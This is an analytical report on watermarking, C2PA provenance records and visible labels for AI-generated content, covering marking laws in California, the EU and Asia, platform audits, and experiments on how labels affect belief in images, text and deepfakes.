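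Anyone can then check the signature with the public key and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the image or the record after signing, the check fails. An editing tool that follows the standard adds its own entry and signs again, so the file accumulates a history. In OpenAI's example, a user generates a picture of a caterpillar and later gives it a Santa hat, and the record lists both steps.

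OpenAI noted in 2024 that signed metadata has no false positives, since an ordinary photograph can't acquire a valid OpenAI signature by chance. Watermark tests are less certain because an ordinary essay can score high on one. But a signature guarantees only who made the claims in the metadata, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. A single signed edit can also change a picture completely.

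The record is easy to lose because it is stored in the image file but isn't part of the visible image. A screenshot copies the picture without the record. Converting the file to another format or uploading it to a website can also remove the record, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. The signature can reveal that someone tampered with a record, but if the whole record is gone, there is nothing left to check.

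Since May 2026, OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside the signed C2PA record. The watermark holds much less information than the record but is more likely to survive a screenshot. Susser and colleagues describe signatures and watermarks as functional opposites, because altering a file should break a signature but not a watermark.

A checker that looks for both a watermark and a provenance record may find only one of them. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, gives a sample result in which the C2PA record is present and trusted but the SynthID watermark is not found. This result is easy to interpret because a valid signature from OpenAI is sufficient evidence on its own. A watermark without a record is also easy to interpret, since a screenshot would lose the record but keep the watermark.

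An image is hard to classify when its signed record describes an ordinary photograph but its watermark indicates AI. Someone may have retouched the picture with an AI tool that added nothing to the record, or the watermark detector may have made a mistake. Someone may also have forged the watermark. Kherraz cites experiments in which researchers got detectors to report watermarks in real images. Susser and colleagues mention a 2026 paper arguing that marks and metadata can contradict each other, and neither is reliable enough to override the other automatically. This matters most when somebody wants to discredit genuine footage, because a forged watermark could pass for proof that the footage is fake.

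### Why a missing mark proves nothing

The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person made something. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many reasons why a check may find no mark in text or files that came from Claude. The passage may be too short, or someone may have edited it heavily or mixed it into other writing. An older model may have produced it before Anthropic added marking, and a file may have lost its metadata. Even if none of these applied, a negative result would rule out only Claude, because other companies' models use different keys or no watermark. OpenAI's public tool for images and audio therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no signal.

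A missing signature would be informative only if nearly all genuine material were signed, and Kherraz proposes working towards that. Cameras and microphones would sign what they record, using a chip next to the sensor, and people would learn to doubt recordings without a valid signature. Governments could regulate hardware manufacturers more easily than people able to run an AI model, because there are far fewer manufacturers. But cropping or brightening a photograph breaks the original signature, so a viewer would have to compare the edited version with the signed original. A unique key in each camera could also help a hostile government identify a journalist. Kherraz suggests giving each device many keys to reduce that risk. The proposal doesn't help with text, because no sensor records it.

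Checking for watermarks has become easier for pictures and sound. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. But Anthropic and OpenAI offer their text detectors only to approved organisations, so a reader who receives a suspicious email can't test it. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Nemecek and colleagues explain that open access is also a security risk, because people who can query a detector freely can learn how to evade it.

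### Open-weight models

Watermarks depend on the provider running the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the model on their own hardware. According to Google's documentation, its text watermark requires only a setting in the software that generates the text, with no change to the model. Whoever runs the model can therefore leave the watermark out. C2PA has the same weakness, because whoever runs the software decides whether it signs anything.

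Researchers have proposed building the watermark into a model's parameters, which would make it harder to leave out. People who wanted unmarked output could still use a different model, including those already in circulation. Kherraz doubts that any law could close this gap, since some countries would have reasons to attract the companies that others had regulated. Srinivasan's more modest goal is to make evasion inconvenient enough that most AI-made content stays detectable. This would help against casual misuse, but Srinivasan accepts that it would be of limited use where the stakes are high.

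### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it released one. An August 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, said the tool had been ready for about a year and staff had debated it for roughly two. One insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI responded the same day by updating its earlier post. It wrote that the method was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing, but that bad actors could easily defeat it by altering the whole text. The method might also stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a legitimate writing aid. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. OpenAI had prioritised images and sound because they were widely considered riskier.

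The Journal reported a commercial reason that was not on OpenAI's list. Willison (2024) quotes its account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. But among ChatGPT users, 69 per cent expected it to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The surveys show why a company might hesitate to be the first to use watermarks, even with a method it considered accurate, though they don't prove that fear of losing customers decided the matter.

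OpenAI partly reversed its decision in October 2026, in response to the EU's AI Act. It is adding textGrain to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union and offering it elsewhere only as an option for business customers. The earlier objections still apply, because rewording and translation also weaken textGrain. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, explaining that it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. If the commercial worry was important, a rule that covers every large provider removes much of it, at least where the rule applies.

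### Which conditions marks meet

Marks meet the accuracy condition better than the other three conditions for a successful fix. A valid C2PA signature is very reliable. A watermark can be too in images, sound or a few hundred words of unedited prose, but it often isn't in text that is short, heavily edited or predictable. Coverage is good for the large companies' own products but poor for deliberate deception, because someone planning to deceive can choose a model that adds no mark.

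A mark does not meet the third condition by itself, because it has no effect until someone checks for it and acts on the result. A platform might label the post, for example, or a teacher might question a student. The fourth condition, that harm falls, depends on what they do next. Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI-made material a whole platform contains, which doesn't require judging individual items.

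All four conditions can hold when nobody wants to remove the mark and the same organisation adds it, checks for it and acts on it. For example, training a new model on older models' output can make the new model worse, so an AI company can search its training data for its own watermark and discard the passages it finds. It will miss some passages and discard a little human writing, but nobody is accused of anything as a result.

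## Marking laws and what companies have done to comply

Most AI-made content involves several parties. For example, one company's model makes a picture, a user posts it, and another company's platform shows it to strangers. A marking rule therefore has to specify who must add the mark and who must look for it. Governments first asked companies to mark content voluntarily. Since August 2026, California and the European Union have required it by law.

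### Promises and an executive order

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden administration. They agreed to develop watermarks, provenance records or both to tell people when sound or pictures came from AI. They also agreed to work on tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular recording or image. These commitments did not cover text and had no deadline or penalty.

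On marking, President Biden's executive order that October mostly told federal agencies to report on standards and methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-made content. It described a watermark as information that is "typically difficult to remove". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the resulting guide in 2024, was less confident. In a passage that Fábrega and colleagues quote, NIST listed cropping, compression and a simple find-and-replace among the things that can remove some marks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AI order that followed contained no watermarking mandates. NIST's guide remained in place after the revocation, but following it is voluntary.

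### What 43 bills and laws asked for

With no federal rule, most American proposals came from the states. Fábrega and colleagues searched legislative trackers and official sites for documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025, using terms such as "watermark" and "deepfake". Of the 43 legislative documents they kept, 32 came from 18 states, ten came from Congress, and one was the EU's AI Act. Two researchers coded each document by the content it covered, who had to do what, and the penalty for not doing it. About half of the documents mentioned no penalty.

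Seven of the 43 marking proposals became law: the AI Act, two bills in California, and one each in Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin. Most of the other 36 died automatically when a legislative session ended. Louisiana's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it, citing free speech and the need for more study. Most American bills of any kind never pass, so the low success rate is weak evidence about marking in particular.

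Twenty-five of the documents relied only on requiring users to disclose that the content they publish is AI-made. Seventeen dealt with elections and political advertising. Such a rule is easy to write and needs no watermark. But a campaign that wants voters to believe a fake recording of an opponent has a strong incentive not to label it, and an authority has to find the fake before it can punish the campaign for leaving off the label. Colorado's law also expects users to record the tool and the time of creation in the file's metadata. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that most people know how to do this.

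Many drafts were also vague about what counts as AI-made. Seventeen covered anything produced with any use of AI, which could include a photograph brightened automatically by a phone or an essay run through a spelling checker. Other drafts were oddly precise about the label. One Pennsylvania bill would apparently have required a mark covering 30 per cent of an image, at no less than half opacity.

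Only 14 documents imposed a duty on providers, and in all 14 it was a broad requirement on the model's outputs. Fábrega and colleagues' most serious criticism is that such a duty, taken literally, can be impossible to meet. For instance, a request for a single vowel or for the first sentence of *Moby-Dick* leaves almost no choice of words in which to embed a text watermark. Computer scientists therefore promise a mark only when an output meets certain conditions, and legislators could write the duty the same way.

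A court is unlikely to fine a company for failing to mark a single letter. A 60-word email or a page of computer code is a harder case, because a detector may not find the mark and the provider cannot tell from the bill whether it has done enough. This criticism applies less to pictures and sound, which are easier to mark.

Fourteen of the bills required some kind of hidden disclosure, but only two, both Californian, mentioned a process for detecting it. Read literally, the other 12 would accept a watermark that nobody could detect. Seven documents banned removing marks, and only Ohio's limited the ban to people who meant to conceal that content came from AI. Ordinary image compression can destroy a watermark, so under the other six, someone who shrinks an image to email it could be breaking the law. Those six could also stop researchers from testing how easily a mark comes off.

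Fábrega and colleagues also complain that policymakers rarely explain how marking would reduce the harms they cite, such as fraud and political lies, which existed long before generative AI.

### The Californian and European rules

SB 942, one of the two Californian bills that mentioned detection, became law in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers that take effect later. The marking rules in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on the same day. The chairs of the European group on marking say that California's law played an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate their own rules (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

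Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains the Californian duties, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the European duty on providers. The main differences are these:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Providers | Those with more than one million monthly users | Providers of any size |
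| Hidden mark | Required; must give the system's name and version and the date | Required; must be machine-readable |
| Visible label | Providers must offer it as an option | Deployers must label deepfakes and some text on public matters |
| Detection | Providers must offer a free public tool | Output must be detectable as AI-made |
| Fines | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) |

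Both laws also say how durable a mark should be. California requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The AI Act requires solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The last clause of California's requirement gives companies nearly the same excuse as the AI Act does, although the rest of its wording sounds much stricter. The AI Act also lets providers take account of cost and of the limits of each type of content, while California's clause mentions only technical feasibility.

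Fábrega and colleagues object to these feasibility clauses because robustness is not a single quantity. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, and another the reverse, so a company can't tell from "as robust as feasible" which to choose. The most robust visible mark would cover the whole picture. The European wording handles that extreme case better because it lets a company weigh robustness against other things, but it gives a regulator no numerical standard to enforce.

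They also warn that the details California requires may not fit in a text watermark, which can usually hold only a few bits of information. This doesn't matter much, because the law's marking duties don't cover text, and a C2PA record attached to an image has plenty of space for a name, a version and a date.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, provides much of the detail missing from Article 50. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. According to the Commission, the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. One section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers visible labels by deployers, including an optional EU icon.

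Signing the code gives companies a more predictable way to show that they comply with the law, because the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that its marks are good enough.

Deployers must label AI-generated text only if it is published to inform people on matters of public interest. The European Commission notes that this duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an article drafted by a chatbot without a label, as long as an editor reviews it and the paper takes editorial responsibility.

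The drafters also had to deal with passages too short to mark well. Critics had complained that watermarking would make AI writing worse. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The threshold is a sensible way to handle outputs as short as a single vowel, but 200 tokens is also the length at which OpenAI's detector missed about one in five marked psychology passages. A company can therefore follow the code in good faith and still produce a good deal of text that its own detector won't recognise.

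### China, India and South Korea

China issued rules on synthetic media in 2022. Since September 2025 it has required such media to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must look for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require platforms to label synthetic content. The largest platforms must also ask users to declare such content and check their declarations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people when content comes from generative AI, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

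China and India imposed duties on platforms from the start. California's duties for platforms begin in January 2027, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers of AI systems. Platform duties matter because ordinary viewers learn about a hidden mark mainly through the platform that shows them the content.

### What companies did by the deadlines

Anthropic signed the section of the code for providers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, describes the company as one of the first large developers to explain in practical terms how it would comply. In August, Anthropic promised that new Claude models would mark their output from launch and said it was still working on marks for older ones. OpenAI announced its text watermark two months later, but in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* it calls text watermarking and detection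 "early technologies with significant limitations".

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, gave providers extra time, until 2 December, to mark the output of any system that was on the European market before 2 August. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that these systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer.

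When the grace period ended, providers of these older systems became liable to the same fines as everyone else. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the EU was still writing its common standards for marks and for detectors that work across companies. It also reports that on 28 October Poland opened the first national AI enforcement office in the EU, which can inspect and fine companies and order systems out of use. Neither this report nor Jarovsky mentions any enforcement case over marking, but both date from the day the grace period ended. In California, only the attorney general and other public authorities can sue under the transparency law, so a person deceived by an unmarked image has no claim under it.

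On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as those that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A watermark would do little for the person pictured, who is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

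Companies can fully comply with the marking duty and still leave the public uninformed. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless the platform displays a label or there is a detector that anyone can use.

### Audits of labels and detectors

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit, spending three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, even though no other company needed to cooperate. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure behind C2PA,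 said that many platforms read the provenance record but sometimes use it only internally and show users nothing.

Indicator ran its second audit in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent of the test posts they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. But whether a post got a label still depended on how the file was made, which device uploaded it and where it was posted. Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to images from its meta.ai site, although the company sits on the standard's steering committee.

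These tests were easy in that the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the auditors did not try to hide that the files were AI-made. Platforms would presumably label even fewer files from someone who used an unmarked model or removed the marks first. The published totals also count only missed labels, so they don't measure how often platforms label a genuine photograph as AI-made.

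The new laws were in force by the third audit, in August 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose web traffic appeared to put them above California's threshold. The group included the largest providers, along with the image generator Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The auditors ran 243 tests and found that only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

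Indicator concluded that the seven companies seemed to be in breach of both laws. This looks right for California, if the traffic estimates are accurate, because the duty to offer a detector applied immediately. The European case is less clear because Article 50(2) requires detectable output but does not explicitly require each provider to run a public tool. Only the 82 companies that signed the code's section for providers had agreed to build one, and older systems had until December to comply.

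### Were the promises too weak or the laws too early?

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator the March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The audits support him most clearly in cases where one company controlled every step, such as Meta, which could have attached a record to its own images and read it on its own platform without any advance in watermarking. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, said platforms have the skill to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

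Companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate. OpenAI's surveys suggested that a provider may lose users to a rival that doesn't mark its output. Platforms may lose attention. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage less with media once they know it is AI-made. The law seems able to overcome this reluctance, at least among providers, since OpenAI released a text watermark only when European law required it.

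The improvement between the first two audits came when both laws were less than a year away. Companies may have been preparing for the laws, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that voluntary action was slowly working.

The opposite view is that legislators required more than the technology could deliver. OpenAI's description of text watermarking as an early technology is self-interested, but the evidence on short and reworded passages mostly supports it. The unfinished European standards also support this view, as does SB 1000 to a lesser degree. That bill was pending in August 2026, when California's law took effect. Becker's office said the bill would address "implementation challenges". According to Morgan Lewis, it would also have extended the law to providers of any size, while dropping the optional visible label and replacing the detector with a tool for verifying disclosures.

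Technical difficulty explains much less about companies' failures with pictures. Compression and cropping don't explain why a company has no public detector, since it could at least publish a page that reads its own C2PA records. It is less clear why some detectors missed their own company's images. One miss was enough to fail that test, and the cause could be a weak watermark, a lost record or careless engineering. After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, told Indicator that companies held back by real technical obstacles should identify them specifically so that others can help.

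There is therefore a good case for requiring marks on images, video and audio, where the methods exist and companies have been slow to use them. For text, European law requires more than a watermark can reliably do, and California's decision to leave text out was more realistic.

Both audits of platform labels took place before the laws applied, so they can't show whether legal duties work better than promises. California's law will allow a test from 1 January 2027, when large platforms must start detecting provenance data and showing it to users. If Instagram still labels only one AI image in seven after that, the lack of a legal duty can no longer explain it.

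## Whether visible labels change what people believe

Platforms often fail to label AI-made posts, and a label prevents deception only if viewers notice it, accept it and then believe the content less. Researchers have been testing this since 2022. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they tested different labels on different kinds of content.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of label. Process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how someone made the content. Harm-based labels warn that the content may mislead people, whatever tools its maker used.

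Two posts from an experiment in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) show the difference between process labels and harm labels. One paired an AI-made picture with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*. The other paired a genuine photograph with the false claim that someone had seen an unknown species at Chernobyl. A process label belongs only on the first post, and a harm label only on the second. A reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false", and no label to mean "true", would misjudge both claims.

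The EU's AI Act and most of the American proposals require a process label on deepfakes. This is easier to administer than a harm label because nobody has to decide whether a claim is true. But lawmakers usually justify it as a way to prevent deception, which is the purpose of a harm label.

### Labels on pictures

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two online experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels in a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

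Every label reduced belief, but not by much. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 means that the typical person who saw the label believed the post about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who didn't. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, or to the 37th percentile by the same calculation.

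The wording made more difference to what people said they would do. The label "AI-generated" on its own had no significant effect on willingness to share, like or comment in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share. People may share a picture because it is funny even if they doubt it, so reducing belief may not stop it from spreading.

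All the pictures in these experiments were misleading, so any label that lowered belief looked like a success. Höltervennhoff and colleagues added true claims and genuine photographs. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-made or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI-made picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled one in three posts, leaving the label off some AI-made pictures and putting it on some genuine photographs.

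When false claims had AI-made pictures, labelling the pictures raised the share of claims that participants rejected from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But the groups that saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI-made pictures and accepted more false claims with genuine photographs. They seem to have relied on the label rather than examining the claims more carefully. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than the group without labels. That difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that they improve judgement in general. Even so, 75.7 per cent of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

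The even mix of posts was artificial. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI-made pictures in circulation, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. They also note that most news organisations don't yet use realistic AI pictures. If nearly all the AI-made "news" pictures on a platform accompany false claims, people who treat the label as a sign of falsehood will usually be right. The label would not help them with genuine photographs that someone has cropped or taken out of context, which remain a common form of deception.

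### Labels on text

Labels seem to have less effect on arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They chose subjects on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

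The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92 per cent of the people given a label believed it, the label did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in support by 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the messages' persuasive effect. Older participants were a partial exception, since the message persuaded them about three points less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had.

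A British experiment did find that a label lowered perceived accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did. They were less interested in learning about the policy, but they supported it just as much. The researchers drew their sample at random from British addresses, which makes it more representative than the volunteer panels in most of this research.

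In a study in China, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours debunked by experts. Some posts, chosen at random for each reader, carried a red label saying the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones.

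Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made the rumours look more factual because readers regard machines as objective. They think this may be more common in China, where attitudes to AI are warmer, but they didn't compare countries. A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had selected accurate posts that test readers found credible and rumours that test readers found doubtful, so less certainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, producing the same pattern. On either explanation, the label made it harder to tell accurate posts from rumours. But eight posts on two topics are a small basis for a general claim, and Lin and Zhang knew of no earlier study with this result.

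### Warnings on deepfake confessions

Video is a harder test because a recording seems to be evidence that something happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own deepfakes so no participant could have seen them before. In two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit to taking a bribe. In a third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". After watching, all participants rated the person's guilt from −3 to +3, where 0 meant "impossible to say".

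The second experiment, with 275 Americans, allows the fullest comparison. People who watched the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, and those who had read the warning gave 0.62. A control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the confession, and gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed about five-eighths of the deepfake's influence.

The other two experiments, with 175 and 223 people, also found that some influence remained, even among participants who accepted that the video was fake. About half of these participants still relied on what Carter or the influencer had said in the video to judge them guilty.

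Clark and Lewandowsky preregistered all three studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Their summary that most participants relied on the deepfake despite the warning is only just fair, since the shares were 53, 47 and 56 per cent. They acknowledge that the fictional setting may have affected the answers. Viewers can consider a film character guilty even though they know the film is made up, and some participants may have judged Carter in the same way. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a labelled deepfake of a real person would still influence viewers.

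Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. The warning combined both sorts of label by stating that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who never saw the video. The warning and a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions together removed only about half of the effect.

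Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. The deepfake supplied the only suspect, so participants kept relying on it. If that is right, a label would work better when paired with a true account of what happened. But this case was also fictional, and some participants may have assumed that the story needed a culprit.

### Why the results differ

Studies of labels disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that the same label on the same article lowered perceived accuracy but not support for the policy. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" reduced belief but not the wish to share. A study that measures perceived accuracy is therefore more likely to report that labels work than one that measures attitudes or behaviour.

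The effect of a label also depends on the type of content. A reader can judge an argument for paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never spoke the words. So it makes sense that warnings had a large effect on the deepfake confessions and AI labels had almost none on the policy messages. The labels' lack of effect is not obviously a failure. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so a label that made them less persuasive would have turned people against sound arguments.

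Wording and placement explain some of the remaining differences in results. The label in the Gallegos experiment credited an "expert AI model", which may have offset some distrust, while the British label named ChatGPT. Participants read the deepfake warnings before the videos began, but some participants in the Wittenberg experiments said they hadn't noticed the banner at first. Labels in a busy social media feed are probably even easier to miss.

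These effects may also change as people get used to AI. When Wang and colleagues first explained to readers what generative AI was and that news organisations increasingly used it, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy less. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about the technology.

### Unlabelled content can look more authentic

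When some posts carry labels, people may draw conclusions about the posts that don't. Research on fact-checking found, before AI labels existed, that people trust unmarked items more when other items carry a warning, apparently because they assume someone has checked the unmarked ones. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

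The best evidence on AI labels comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that people who saw labels accepted more false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. Those photographs were correctly unlabelled, so even a perfect labelling system could have this side effect. The study did not establish whether participants took a missing label as a sign of truth or concentrated on spotting AI and forgot about older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines did not find this side effect, so it may be specific to pictures.

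Gaps in labelling make the problem worse, because people then find unlabelled fakes more believable too. Suppose a platform labels one in three AI-made fakes, roughly the rate in Indicator's first audit, and people see every fake equally often. The labels will reduce overall belief in fakes only if each labelled fake loses more than twice as much belief as each unlabelled one gains. A careful deceiver can avoid the label by using a model that adds no mark, and people will then believe the fake more than they would if the platform labelled nothing.

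Users don't trust labels completely. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3 per cent of participants said they had noticed AI-made pictures without a label, although there were none. The question may have prompted that answer. But their judgements followed the labels, so general doubt about a labelling system may not stop people from relying on it.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that platforms also certify authentic material. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose C2PA record confirms it. The label gives viewers evidence that a video is authentic, but most genuine videos have no such record, so people would have to learn not to distrust videos without the label.

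### Real footage can be dismissed as fake

Labels can also make people doubt genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by calling a real recording fake. That excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about deepfakes.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine a claim on social media that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale, they rated one politician's leadership at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other's at 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the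 deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

These differences are large, but an apology also confirms the accusation, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Believing the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings, so much of the gap may have arisen because apologising lowered a politician's ratings. Grohmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues that did include silence. In those experiments, false claims of disinformation helped politicians when the evidence of a scandal was written, but the results for video were inconclusive.

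Mistakenly labelling a real video as fake can make people discount it, just as a politician's lie can. When Clark and Lewandowsky flagged the real video of Carter's confession as a deepfake, the share of viewers who found Carter guilty on the basis of the video fell from 90 to 66 per cent. The same false warning on the influencer's real confession made no significant difference, so the effect is not reliable. Creators have reason to fear mistaken labels too. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it was appearing on pictures they didn't consider AI-made.

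Vague warnings carry a similar risk. A message that only told participants to be aware of deepfakes lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt after they watched the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, although they were not significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such general warnings.

None of these experiments tested whether a whole labelling system makes real footage easier or harder to dismiss, and in principle it could do either. If a platform caught nearly every deepfake, a politician who called a real incriminating video fake would struggle to explain why it had no label. Viewers would then be right to treat unlabelled footage as probably real, but if the platform misses most fakes, the same assumption helps deceivers.

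### Political advertisements

Labels on political advertisements are meant to stop voters from believing something false about a candidate, so the experiments on belief apply to them directly.

In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes gave some viewers false memories of fabricated political scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intentions by up to 20 per cent. But the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text. An advertisement that told the same lie in human-written text might therefore do as much harm, and a law on AI labels would not apply to it.

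A label on a fake confession would probably reduce the damage without preventing it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a two-country study in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even though participants found the videos much less believable than genuine articles. A fuller correction may work better. Participants in *An Average Joe* received an explanation of the deception afterwards, and a follow-up study with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. But few voters would sit through such an explanation after an advertisement.

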